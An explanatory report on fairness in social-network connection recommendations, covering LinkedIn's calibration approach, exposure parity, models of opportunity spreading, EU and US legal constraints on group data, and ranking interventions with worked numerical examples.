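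The company gives several reasons for keeping the two apart. Engineers who build a model may not know enough about how people use the product to decide on social trade-offs. Models also change, sometimes without close monitoring, and so do the law and the needs of different groups. A boost for one group, hidden inside a model, could therefore remain after the reason for it has gone.

The standard for equal treatment is different for the members being recommended and the members who see the suggestions. Recommended members compete for a limited number of places, so LinkedIn requires that those with the same score have the same outcomes, whatever their group. Viewers don't compete with one another, so the company checks that every group of viewers gets at least a minimum quality of suggestions.

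Engineers use group data only if remedies without them fail. They may then correct the final scores by group, as they did for "People Also Viewed", because this is easier to inspect than a change inside the model. They launch the correction only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that using gender in this way is compatible with equal treatment, because it makes a given score mean the same thing for men and women.

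They also admit that calibration may only preserve the status quo and could even harm underrepresented groups. They accept this as "a conscious choice", reasoning that the algorithm would at least not add to existing bias.

In the LinkedIn experiment with fictitious profiles, receivers accepted Black profiles less often than White ones with the same CVs. A calibrated model would learn this difference and pass on the receivers' discrimination. In LinkedIn's published formula, if the tie has a predicted value of 0.5 and viewers are equally likely to invite either person, the lower acceptance rate reduces the Black profile's score by about 4 percent. That could be enough to drop someone near the cut-off from the list.

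As a remedy, LinkedIn proposes exploration, which means sometimes suggesting people who may be good matches but about whom the model has too little data. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of sessions include such people and the other 95 percent use the calibrated ranking. If these people turn out to be good matches, the model learns to suggest them. An AI researcher's suggestions might then shift from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women.

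Exploration helps when the model is wrong about people it has rarely shown, but not when it correctly predicts that receivers refuse one group more often. The example also depends on the total number of suggestions growing, because on a list of fixed length each additional woman replaces a man.

The 2023 paper describes equal treatment in detail but leaves most of the product-equity strategy for later work. A platform that adopted only the equal-treatment part would have accurate scores but might not narrow its gap at all.

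### Why calibration and equal exposure conflict

Exposure parity would go further by requiring that groups receive equal average exposure, but it conflicts with ranking by calibrated scores whenever the groups' connection rates put different shares of their candidates above the cut-off. In the following example, each group has 1,000 candidates, every score is accurate, and the platform has 700 places to fill.

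| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with a 20% chance of connecting | 500 | 200 |
| Candidates with a 10% chance of connecting | 500 | 800 |
| Places when the platform ranks by score | 500 | 200 |
| Places under exposure parity | 350 | 350 |

Ranking by score fills every place with a candidate who has a 20 percent chance of connecting. It shows half of group A and a fifth of group B, and produces 140 ties. Exposure parity replaces 150 of the candidates from A with 150 from B who have a 10 percent chance, so it produces 125 ties.

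Ranking by a calibrated score cannot produce the second list, because the operator would have to score some of B's 10 percent candidates above some of A's 20 percent candidates. The same score would then mean different things for the two groups. There is no conflict if equal shares of both groups are above the cut-off, or if the platform has room for everyone.

The operator can still keep the predictions accurate and use a separate rule to choose whom to show. LinkedIn's framework allows this as a product decision, for example by reserving part of the screen for an underrepresented group and using the model to pick its most promising members. The advantage is that the operator can see how many ties this loses, here 15 out of 140, or 11 percent. The loss is justified if the cross-group ties are worth more than the ties they replace, which neither calibration nor exposure parity takes into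 account.

### A model of opportunity in professional networks

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations*, give the most developed argument that they can be worth more. Their model has two groups, one privileged and one unprivileged, and nobody has a preference for their own group. It works in steps:

1. The platform suggests the same number of links to everyone. Suggested links are free, and any other link has a cost, written γ, for both people. The cost represents the effort of finding and getting to know someone.
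2. People choose their links. They know how likely each group is to receive opportunities, such as job offers or contracts, but not who will get them.
3. Opportunities arrive from outside the network, more often for privileged people.
4. Each person needs only one opportunity. Anyone with more keeps one and passes the rest to randomly chosen contacts, at most one to each. If a contact already has an opportunity, the extra one goes to waste.

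An opportunity is worth 1, so a person's expected benefit is:

Benefit = 1 − (chance of getting none from outside × chance that no contact passes one on) − γ × number of unsuggested links

A network is stable when nobody wants to drop a link and no two people want to add one, even if they could drop others at the same time.

In a small invented example of the mechanism, the privileged and unprivileged groups are equal in size. Privileged people receive two opportunities half the time, unprivileged people receive two a quarter of the time, and both otherwise receive none. Forming a link that the platform did not suggest costs 0.20.

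Without suggestions, two privileged people gain 0.25 each from a link (a 50 percent chance of needing an opportunity times a 50 percent chance that the other has a spare), so they link. Two unprivileged people would gain only 0.19 each, so they don't link. An unprivileged person would gain 0.375 from a link with a privileged one, but the privileged person would gain only 0.125 and refuses. The network ends up completely segregated, although nobody cares about group membership.

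| Situation | Privileged | Unprivileged | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Network without suggestions | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| One own-group suggestion each | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| One random suggestion each | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| One cross-group suggestion each | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.0 |

Suggestions help everyone here because they remove the effort of forming a link. Cross-group suggestions help the most on average because they waste fewer opportunities. When two privileged people are linked, each often has a spare opportunity that the other doesn't need, while an unprivileged contact is more likely to need it.

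Dwork and colleagues prove general versions of these results for large populations. If the groups' opportunities differ enough and link costs are within a certain range, cross-group suggestions raise both the average benefit and the benefit of the worst-off person compared with no suggestions. A higher share of cross-group suggestions also does better than a sufficiently lower one. Cross-group suggestions reduce inequality below its starting level. Without suggestions, inequality can rise above that level, in which case only privileged people gain from the network. These results hold for every stable network that can form under these conditions.

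The strongest claims are based on comparisons with a platform that makes no suggestions, not with one that ignores groups when making them. In the table, random suggestions already achieve most of the gain in the average. Cross-group suggestions add little to that gain, and their main additional effect is on inequality.

The table also shows that privileged people do better with cross-group suggestions than with none, but better still with own-group suggestions. A platform that switched from own-group to cross-group suggestions would therefore leave them worse off.

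### Testing the model's assumptions

In the model, every suggested link forms, because a free link never hurts the person who accepts it. On real platforms, most suggestions don't produce a link. Receivers in the LinkedIn experiment accepted about a quarter of requests, and many suggestions never lead to a request.

Suppose only 10 percent of cross-group suggestions in the invented case become links, and everyone else behaves as they would without suggestions. The ratio between the groups then falls from 2.2 to 1.9, not to 1.0. If fewer than about 7 percent become links, the ratio stays above 2.0, its level before the network.

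Cross-group suggestions raise the average benefit more than own-group suggestions only if they succeed at least 86 percent as often. The acceptance rates in the LinkedIn experiment, 23 percent for cross-group and 26 percent for own-group suggestions, give a ratio of 88 percent, which would just meet this condition. In the invented funnel described earlier, the ratio was 84 percent, just below it. A modest reluctance to connect across groups can therefore cancel the gain in total welfare over own-group suggestions, even though cross-group suggestions would still reduce inequality.

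The inequality also has to be large. In the invented case, the advantage of cross-group over own-group suggestions is half the square of the difference between the groups' chances of starting with nothing. Those chances are 50 and 75 percent, which gives an advantage of 0.031. If they were 50 and 55 percent, it would be 25 times smaller. In Dwork and colleagues' calculations, which used a link cost of 0.04, one cross-group suggestion per person was certain to reduce inequality only when privileged people started out about three times as well off.

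More suggestions aren't always better, either. If everyone in the invented case received two cross-group suggestions instead of one, the average benefit would fall from 0.63 to 0.60, and both groups would lose. Each person would still have at most one spare opportunity to pass on, and two contacts would more often send theirs to the same person. Nobody would drop a link, because each person gains from having it and the loss falls on the other person's contacts. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (2025), the longer version of the paper, explains that its welfare result is surprising because such congestion can leave a population worse off when links become easier to form.

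A link that takes no effort to form may also be of little use, since Dwork and colleagues remark that relationships in which people make no effort rarely carry information about jobs. Accepting a suggestion spares people the effort of finding someone, but not of getting to know them. Their results still hold if a suggestion only reduces the effort, as long as it does so enough for privileged people to accept. The second stage of the LinkedIn experiment gives these results some support, as about a fifth of new contacts answered a request for career advice, with no meaningful difference by race.

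Dwork and colleagues cite a model by the economist Chika Okafor that reaches a different conclusion about integration. In it, both groups do equally well in the labour market when their networks are completely segregated, but partial integration creates inequality. People in the model prefer their own group, and opportunities pass from the minority to the majority. Since most suggestions fail, partial integration is the most a platform can expect, so an operator can't assume that every step towards mixing helps the minority.

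The groups in the 2026 model differ in privilege, whereas platforms usually know users' gender or perhaps their ethnicity. A suggestion that connects a female executive with a male executive crosses gender lines but does not spread opportunities. The argument for favouring cross-group suggestions is therefore strongest where group membership closely tracks access to opportunities. The researchers leave the case of imperfect information about individuals for future work.

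### What users want

The simplest objection to favouring cross-group suggestions is that people show what they want through the friends they add. In the exposure example, the operator gave up 15 ties that people would have chosen, in exchange for a mix they had not asked for.

Clicks are an imperfect guide to what people want, though. Evsyukova and colleagues surveyed 500 American LinkedIn users, and 92 percent regarded it as a job-networking platform rather than social media. In LinkedIn's experiments, moderately weak ties were most useful for finding jobs, and a ranking based only on familiarity would offer fewer of them. A list with more of these ties may therefore be better for someone who joined to find work, even if it produces slightly fewer connections. This argument is much weaker on a platform people use to keep up with friends, because they joined for the connections themselves.

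There is little sign that more varied suggestions drive new users away, although the Twitter experiment that tested this did not vary which groups the suggested accounts belonged to.

### Unwanted contact and unequal burdens

More exposure can bring unwanted contact, particularly for women. LinkedIn checked for this after its correction gave women more exposure, and the rate at which they reported connection requests barely changed. But if a woman receives 20 percent more requests and the same proportion are unwelcome, she gets 20 percent more unwelcome requests. Reports also don't capture unwelcome messages that people ignore or delete. Unwanted contact is probably less common on LinkedIn than elsewhere, since users in the survey ranked dating last among their reasons for being there. An operator should therefore count reports and blocks per person as well as per request, and should not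 assume that LinkedIn's result applies to a general social network.

The burden is especially uneven when one group is small. Suppose a platform with 900 majority members and 100 minority members reserves two of every viewer's ten suggestions for the other group. Minority members then appear 1,800 times in the majority's suggestions, an average of 18 times each, while majority members appear 200 times in the minority's suggestions, an average of about 0.2 times each. If a tenth of suggestions lead to a request, each minority member receives nearly two requests from the majority on average, while most majority members receive none from the minority.

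If everyone gets two cross-group suggestions, a small minority has to fill two places for every majority member, even though the rule seems equal. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by giving each minority member a fixed number of cross-group suggestions and each majority member proportionally fewer. With two per minority member, the majority would see 200 cross-group suggestions in total instead of 1,800. An operator who wants the benefits found in the model should copy this feature.

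The risk also varies between places. Cross-gender friendships on Facebook are much rarer in some countries than in others, but friendship data can't show whether women in a region with few of them want more contact with men or whether relatives would punish them for it. If they would be punished, showing a woman's name and photo to men she doesn't know could harm her even if she declined every request. LinkedIn published one set of rates for all women, so its results can't rule out such harm in particular countries.

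Leaving women out of men's suggestions in those places would also limit women's access to professional contacts, which might be especially valuable there because women's participation in paid work tends to lag further behind men's. Letting members decide whether people outside their existing circle can see them in suggestions, with the more private setting as the default where the risk is high, is better than a global target or a regional ban.

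In its guidelines on protecting minors online, the European Commission (2025) recommends that platforms never suggest minors' accounts to adults and that they turn off account suggestions for minors by default. Any suggestions a minor does receive should favour verified accounts and people connected to the minor's own network or in the same age range. For age, then, own-group suggestions are the safer choice. The guidelines also favour friends of friends, which could limit ethnic mixing among teenagers, although an operator could still favour same-age candidates from other ethnic groups within that network.

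### The value of own-group ties

Own-group ties can give a minority practical help as well as a sense of belonging. Recent migrants, for example, may need people who speak their language and have dealt with the same offices. For a Syrian in Germany, replacing suggestions of other Syrians with suggestions of Germans could make it easier to find work but harder to find support. The 2026 model can't capture this loss because it measures only whether a person gets an opportunity.

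Some evidence counts against own-group ties, since more of them can make a small minority less visible. The two kinds of tie can also serve different purposes, so an operator can suggest both. One approach is to give newcomers enough own-group suggestions to find a community and add cross-group ones later. However, people form much of their online network in the first month, so the later suggestions could be less effective if they come too late. No published experiment appears to have tested the timing.

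### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and health, but not gender. An operator can therefore process gender under the ordinary rules but needs a specific legal basis to process ethnicity.

That basis widened in July 2026. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to providers and users of other AI systems, which would include friend suggestions. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers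 restored the stricter test of "strict necessity".

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets the conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The operator limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The operator deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
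- The operator's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as friend suggestions do when the platform trains on its own logs. A professional network could probably make this case more easily than a site for sharing holiday photos, because exclusion from professional contacts can affect people's access to work.

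Article 4a's conditions match LinkedIn's rule that group data are a last resort. They fit an audit well but a permanent correction less well, because LinkedIn's method adjusts each person's score according to group and so needs the group label every time it makes a suggestion. It's unclear how an operator could do this with ethnicity and also delete the data once it had corrected the bias. Favouring cross-group suggestions is even harder to justify under the article, which covers the correction of bias, because the aim is to change an accurate ranking. The article creates no duty to look for bias, so a platform that ignores groups does not violate it.

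Most friend-suggestion systems are probably not high-risk, though a tool that ranks job candidates would be. According to another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems in employment now apply from December 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms. In July 2026, a separate proposal to change the EU's wider data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process, so the rules on group data could change again.

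The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the definition of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, includes contact recommendation. According to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, platforms must describe the main parameters of such systems in plain language. An operator who deliberately favoured cross-group candidates would probably have to disclose it.

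Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their algorithms at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Friend suggestions based on someone's contacts and behaviour are hard to produce without profiling that person. People who choose the alternative might see only popular or local accounts, and a correction for group differences would not reach them.

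How easily people can find the alternative without profiling is disputed. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) complained in March that YouTube makes its version hard to reach. The law is stricter on advertising. According to a European Parliament summary, it bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, but the ban doesn't cover friend suggestions.

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 4a or of the EU's rules on recommender systems, but some state privacy laws restrict how companies use data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes such data, and California lets residents limit its use.

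Civil-rights law affects what an operator may do with the labels. Section 1981, a federal statute from 1866, bans racial discrimination in making contracts and applies to private companies. In June 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to block a grant contest that the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, had opened only to businesses owned by Black women. A friend suggestion is very different from a grant, and it is uncertain how courts would apply the statute to one. But reserving places by race would invite a claim under Section 1981, and correcting scores by race might too, since both treat individuals differently because of their race.

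Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, so a gender correction carries less risk of this kind, but state laws can still apply. In 2023 a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue Facebook over claims that its advertising tools kept insurance ads from women and older people. She sued under the state's Unruh Act, which bans discrimination by businesses.

In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over discrimination in housing ads by agreeing to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race or ethnicity of the people eligible for an ad with those of the people who see it, and narrows the difference. Housing has its own anti-discrimination statute, so the settlement offers limited legal protection to a platform that makes similar corrections to friend suggestions.

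In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. This reduces the federal pressure to fix a group-blind ranking, although some state laws and private lawsuits remain.

Platforms have considerable freedom over ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's posts as protected expression, but it did not decide whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. The case concerned posts, so it settles little about friend suggestions.

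### Choosing by purpose and cause

Calibration is a sensible default when the predictions are wrong, because the operator can defend it without taking a view on how mixed the network should be. To go further and favour cross-group suggestions, the operator needs more reason to believe that the groups have very different opportunities, that cross-group ties spread those opportunities, and that recommended members welcome the extra contact. A professional network is the most likely to meet these conditions.

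The choice depends as much on the cause of the gap as on the platform's purpose. When few cross-group candidates enter the pool, boosting them in the ranking can't do much. When receivers refuse cross-group requests, more suggestions produce more refusals as well as more ties. In the table, "reserving places" means choosing the most promising cross-group candidates with calibrated predictions, and "leave the gap" means continuing to measure it. Legal limits on ethnicity data apply to all these options, so some may be available only for gender.

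| Cause of the gap | Professional network | Network of friends and family | One-way follow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model underrates cross-group pairs | Calibrate by pair of groups | Calibrate by pair of groups | Calibrate by pair of groups |
| Model overrates cross-group pairs | Calibrate, then decide separately whether to reserve places | Calibrate and accept the less mixed list | Calibrate, and check the smaller group's visibility |
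| Few cross-group people in the candidate pool | Widen the pool, and reserve places if opportunities are very unequal | Widen the pool through shared schools, workplaces and clubs | Widen the pool through shared interests |
| Viewers pass over cross-group suggestions | Reserve a few places, and keep them only if useful ties result | Leave the gap, and offer a setting for more varied suggestions | Leave the gap, and offer a setting for more varied suggestions |
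| Receivers refuse cross-group requests | Reserve places so that refusals don't reduce exposure, and limit requests per person | Leave the gap, and protect receivers from repeated requests | Doesn't arise where follows need no consent |
| Cross-group contact is unsafe, or would connect adults with minors | Don't favour it; let adults opt in, and keep minors out of adults' suggestions | Don't favour it; let adults opt in, and keep minors out of adults' suggestions | Don't favour it; let adults opt in, and keep minors out of adults' suggestions |

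## Changing the suggestions and testing the change

An operator can change the candidate pool, the ranking rules, how the model learns, the scores it produces, and the number of suggestions made mainly to gather data. The effects of these changes are easiest to compare on one invented list.

The list has ten places, and each score is a calibrated chance that showing the person leads to an accepted request. Eight of the ten people belong to the viewer's own group, with chances of 24, 22, 20, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 14 percent. Two belong to the other group and rank fourth and tenth, with chances of 19 and 13 percent. Just below the cut-off are an own-group candidate at 12 percent and three cross-group candidates at 11, 10 and 9 percent. If 100 viewers read all ten names on a list like this, they make 178 new ties, 32 of them cross-group.

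| Change | Cross-group places | Accepted requests per 100 lists | Cross-group share of accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 178 | 18% |
| Wider pool, which adds two strong cross-group candidates | 3 | 182 | 27% |
| At least three cross-group places in ten | 3 | 175 | 25% |
| Exposure parity | 4 | 170 | 31% |
| Model retrained on a rebalanced network | 3 | 169 | 25% |
| Cross-group scores raised by 30 percent | 3 | 175 | 25% |
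| Exploration in 5 percent of sessions | 2 | 177 | 18% |

### Widening the candidate pool

In the table's second row, the platform considers former colleagues as well as friends of friends. Two of the colleagues are cross-group candidates with chances of 16 and 15 percent, and they replace the people at 14 and 13 percent. The number of ties and the cross-group share both rise because the old pool left out people the viewer would have liked to meet.

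The effect of changing the suggestions depends on the quality of the new candidates. In 2018, Sanz-Cruzado and Castells tested eight methods on two samples of about 10,000 Twitter users. They measured the share of each method's top ten suggestions that the user went on to retweet, mention or reply to. In the first sample, this hit rate was 6.3 percent for the most accurate method, 5.1 percent for a method based on common contacts, 2.3 percent for suggesting the most popular accounts to everyone, and 0.06 percent for suggesting random accounts. But the last two methods produced by far the most links between different communities in the network.

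Some methods offered a better compromise between accuracy and linking communities. A variant of Twitter's random-walk algorithm had 8 percent fewer hits than the most accurate method in one sample and 12 percent fewer in the other, but linked communities more often in both. These communities were identified from the pattern of links, not from gender or ethnicity. The users never saw the suggestions, so the hit rates probably understate how many people would have accepted an unfamiliar name.

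Widening the pool can also have no effect. If the ranking model was trained on few pairs of the new kind, it may give them all low scores, and the list will look the same as before. The operator can check for this by comparing the cross-group share of the pool with that of the list, as in the earlier funnel analysis.

### Rules for the ranking

The simplest ranking rule reserves a minimum number of places for cross-group candidates. With three reserved places in the invented list, the cross-group candidate at 11 percent replaces the own-group candidate at 14 percent, so 3 fewer requests are accepted per 100 lists. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* showed with a model that even one reserved place can reduce inequality if the groups start far apart.

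Three reserved places at the bottom of the list would attract little attention, so a stricter rule applies at every depth. LinkedIn published one in 2019 for Talent Search, the tool that recruiters use to find candidates:

p × k, rounded down ≤ number of group members in the first k places ≤ p × k, rounded up

Here p is the group's share of everyone who matched the search. If p is 30 percent, the list must have at least one member of the group in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first ten. In the invented list, the cross-group candidate at 13 percent would therefore move from tenth place to seventh.

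The only outside test of Talent Search suggests that such a rule does not guarantee fair rankings. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran the same searches on five consecutive days and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. Minority groups were under-represented near the top of many searches. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day, which could make people in those groups harder to find again when a recruiter repeats a search. The researchers could not tell whether LinkedIn still used the 2019 rule, and some of their gender and race labels were wrong.

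Rounding is part of the problem. A group with 8 percent of the matches is not guaranteed a place until the thirteenth suggestion, so a list of ten can leave it out and still comply. The rule's target also depends on the pool, so if few cross-group people enter the pool, the rule keeps their number in the list low.

Exposure parity goes further by counting candidates' positions as well as their presence. It usually weights each place by 1/log(position + 1), so the first place counts for about three and a half times as much as the tenth. The rule requires average exposure per eligible person to be the same in both groups. In the invented list, cross-group candidates hold 20 percent of the places but only 16 percent of the exposure. If they are 30 percent of the eligible people, they need about 30 percent of the exposure. Putting four of them in fourth, seventh, eighth and tenth place achieves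 this but reduces accepted requests by 8 per 100 lists.

Exposure parity increases mixing for this viewer, who belongs to the larger group. For a viewer from the smaller group, the rule would give about 70 percent of the list's exposure to the larger group, however much that viewer valued own-group contacts. If every list met the rule, suggestions would have the same group mix as random draws from the eligible people.

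Either rule can also place the whole burden on a few people, because an operator can fully meet the target by filling every reserved place with the same popular women. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared 8 recommendation runs on three datasets and found that recommendations that were highly fair between groups could be very unfair between individuals. A cap on how often each person appears would limit this.

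### Training a fairer predictor

Researchers have also tried to change the model itself. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested six link-prediction methods on data from Google+, Facebook and a database of computer science publications. Each method was given 60 percent of the ties and used them to predict the rest. All six found a smaller share of the real ties between men and women than of the real same-gender ties, with gaps of 19 to 30 percentage points.

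The researchers traced this to a difference in density. In all three networks, a same-gender pair was about three times as likely to have a tie as a man and a woman, so the models had many more same-gender ties to learn from. Their remedy, FairLP, edits a copy of the network before training so that both kinds of pair are equally likely to have a tie. It removes same-gender ties and adds ties between men and women. In both cases it chooses the pairs with the fewest common friends, since these edits change the network least.

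In the 100-person network used earlier to compare measures, 13.3 percent of own-group pairs and 5.7 percent of cross-group pairs have ties. To bring both rates to their average of 9.5 percent, FairLP would delete about 109 of the 380 own-group ties and add 80 fictitious cross-group ties.

FairLP reduced the gap in finding real ties by 3 to 51 percent, depending on the method and the network. On a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance, the original methods scored 0.77 to 0.97, and the versions trained on edited networks scored 0.63 to 0.87. In the invented list, the retrained model ranks the 11 percent cross-group candidate above the 14 percent own-group candidate. It also makes an unrelated mistake, showing the 12 percent candidate instead of the 18 percent one, so the total falls to 169.

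This approach has a more basic conflict with calibration. A model that learns from invented cross-group ties will overestimate how often such pairs connect. Later calibrating the scores for each pair of groups will undo most of the effect of the retraining.

A newer method, MORAL, avoids invented ties. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, train a separate model for each kind of pair, for example woman-woman, man-man and woman-man. An algorithm then builds one ranking from the top down, filling each place with the best remaining pair of whichever kind brings the mix so far closest to a target. On six datasets, MORAL matched the target more closely than nine other methods, and 80 to 100 percent of its top 1,000 predictions were correct.

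A 2026 attempt to reproduce these results, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, broadly confirmed them but found errors in the published code, which computed the target from the people in each group instead of from the ties between groups. The original paper reported that a simple re-ranking method from LinkedIn's 2019 work got between 0 and 55 percent of its predictions right. In the corrected tests, the method got 75 to 100 percent right, the same as MORAL to two decimal places, and came nearly as close to the target as MORAL did. Operators may therefore gain little from training separate models instead of re-ranking the output of an existing one, which is much easier.

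MORAL's usual target is the mix of existing ties. In two samples from the Slovak network Pokec, 5 percent of ties cross group lines, so MORAL would aim for 5 percent in its predictions. (The paper's text, tables and code disagree on whether these groups are genders or regions.) Matching the existing mix keeps the algorithm from widening a gap but does not narrow it. The target also applies to one ranking of all pairs in the network, so a user could still see suggestions from only one group. With four ethnic groups, the method needs ten models, one for each combination of groups, and the models for rare combinations have the least training data.

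### Adjusting finished scores

A platform can adjust the scores its model produces without changing the model. If the scores are inaccurate, the adjustment corrects them, which is called calibration, as in LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" list. If the scores are already accurate, raising those of cross-group candidates makes them less accurate.

Boosting cross-group scores changes who is on the list in steps. A 20 percent boost reorders the invented list but leaves the same people on it. At 30 percent, the candidate at 11 percent rises to 14.3 and replaces the own-group candidate at 14, with the same result as three reserved places. At 60 percent, a fourth cross-group candidate gets in and the total falls to 170. A boost would change lists a great deal for viewers with many cross-group candidates near the cut-off, and not at all for viewers with none. A minimum share gives more predictable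 lists, but a boost does less damage for viewers who have no good cross-group candidates.

Sanz-Cruzado and Castells tested a weight that controls how strongly the ranking of suggestions favors links between communities. They varied it in steps of 0.1 from 0, which kept the original ranking, to 1, which considered only diversity. Accuracy fell as diversity rose with all three diversity measures they used. An operator could repeat this procedure on past data to plot the trade-off and choose a few settings for a live test.

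VentureBeat reports that LinkedIn made a related change on its live site, re-ranking People You May Know so that qualified members who rarely use the site were equally represented in suggestions. These members received 5.44 percent more invitations and made 4.8 percent more connections, without a major effect on frequent users. A separate change steered invitations away from people who already had many. Invitations fell by 1 percent, but visits from the people who received them rose by 1 percent, so a fall in invitations is not necessarily a loss. Both changes were based on how active or popular members were, not on gender or ethnicity.

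### A small budget for exploration

In the illustration by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the platform explores in 5 percent of sessions.

In the invented list, an exploratory session gives the ninth and tenth places to two cross-group candidates with predicted chances of 3 percent. 100 such lists produce 157 ties instead of 178. Since only one session in twenty is exploratory, the average falls by about 1 tie per 100 lists, or 0.6 percent. Filling all ten places with such candidates in those sessions would lower the average by about 4 percent, so it is better to use only a few places.

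The platform would learn quickly. With a million daily sessions, it would collect 100,000 exploratory outcomes a day. Splitting these evenly over four gender combinations and ten score bands would give 2,500 per cell. If the predicted rate of 3 percent is right, a cell should have about 75 ties, and chance would rarely change this by more than 20. If the true rate is 12 percent, the cell should have about 300.

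Exploration has little effect on the cross-group share until the model has learned from it, and none if the low scores turn out to be accurate. It also can't reach people outside the candidate pool. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues add in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) that showing people at random inevitably worsens members' experience, so the amount of exploration should stay small. The operator should also limit how often each person appears in exploring sessions, or the same few people will receive the unwanted requests.

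### When fair lists still let networks drift apart

All of these methods evaluate a list at one moment. Akpinar and colleagues simulated what happens when a platform applies a fairness rule to every list for a long time. Three of the four researchers had worked at LinkedIn.

The simulated network has 1,000 members, 65 percent from a majority group and 35 percent from a minority. At the start, majority members have an average of 34 connections, about 30 percent more than the minority average of 26. At each of the simulation's 2,500 steps, some members see a list of 20 people chosen from everyone they are not yet connected to.

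The chance that a suggestion becomes a tie rises with the size of the viewer's network, the number of common connections, and similarity across 30 invented traits. Group membership does not directly affect this chance, but members of the same group tend to have more similar traits. Members with larger networks also see suggestion lists more often. At the starting averages, a majority member would see a list about every 595 steps and a minority member about every 657, so a majority member would see roughly 10 percent more lists.

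The researchers compared the unconstrained ranking with exposure parity and with a second rule they call dynamic parity of utility. This rule multiplies each person's exposure by the chance of a tie and makes the average of that product equal across the groups. Being recommended should then bring each group new ties in proportion to its size.

| | No rule | Exposure parity | Dynamic parity of utility |
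|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule controls | Nothing | Majority's share of exposure: 66.3% (75.5% without the rule) | Majority's share of recommended people who gained a tie: 65.4% |
| Extra connections for the average minority member, compared with no rule | 0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Gap in average network size | Doubled, from 30% to 60% | Still grew, but more slowly | Grew more slowly still |

Both rules almost exactly met their target of 65 percent, so an auditor who checked the lists at any point would have found them fair. But majority members kept gaining more connections, because they looked at more lists and were more successful with each one. Under the second rule, the majority's share of all new connections, counting both ends of each tie, averaged 68.7 percent. Each majority member therefore gained, on average, about 18 percent more new connections than each minority member.

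This average is slightly below the majority's starting share of all connections, about 71 percent, yet the researchers report that the majority's share rose under this rule. The most likely explanation is that the later steps, when more ties formed, were more unequal than the average step. An operator should track both the absolute and the relative gap, since the two may not move together.

### Why the gap persists: the urn model

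To explain the result, Akpinar and colleagues used a simpler model based on a Pólya urn. In the classic version, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so a colour that is ahead tends to stay ahead. Here, each ball stands for one end of a tie, and its colour shows the group of the person at that end. A newcomer draws a ball, and well-connected people are more likely to be drawn because they have more balls. The two connect with a probability that depends on their groups. If they don't connect, the newcomer keeps drawing until one tie forms. The urn then gains a ball for each of the two people.

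Exposure parity changes only the draw. Instead of drawing from all the balls together, the platform first picks the group in proportion to its population. Suppose newcomers are twice as likely to connect with someone from their own group. With a minority of 35 percent, the model gives the following long-run results:

| | Minority's share of connections | Average majority network compared with average minority network |
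|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32.3% | 13% larger |
| Exposure parity | 33.5% | 7% larger |
| Equal average networks | 35% | Same size |

Under exposure parity, both majority and minority newcomers are suggested a minority member 35 percent of the time. Majority newcomers pass over many of these suggestions and connect with a minority member only 21 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for minority newcomers. Because there are more majority newcomers, minority members make up only 32 percent of the people newcomers connect with. The newcomers themselves are 35 percent minority, so minority members make up 33.5 percent when both ends of each new connection are counted. The rule removes the advantage of already having more connections, but not the effect of people's preferences.

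The researchers prove that a different rule would equalise the networks. The rule discards some draws before the newcomer sees them, and adjusts how many it discards as the network changes. In this example, once the networks are equal in size, the platform keeps two-thirds of the cross-group draws and one-third of the own-group ones. Majority newcomers' suggestions would then be 52 percent minority members, and minority newcomers' suggestions would be 79 percent majority members. This completely offsets people's preferences, and it leaves minority newcomers few suggestions from their own group.

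The counterpart of this rule in the larger simulation is dynamic parity of utility. It failed there because majority members used suggestions more often and more successfully, whereas the urn model gives every newcomer exactly one tie. The operator therefore has to measure how many lists of suggestions each group sees and how many ties result per list. One remedy would be to prompt people with few connections more often, for example by email.

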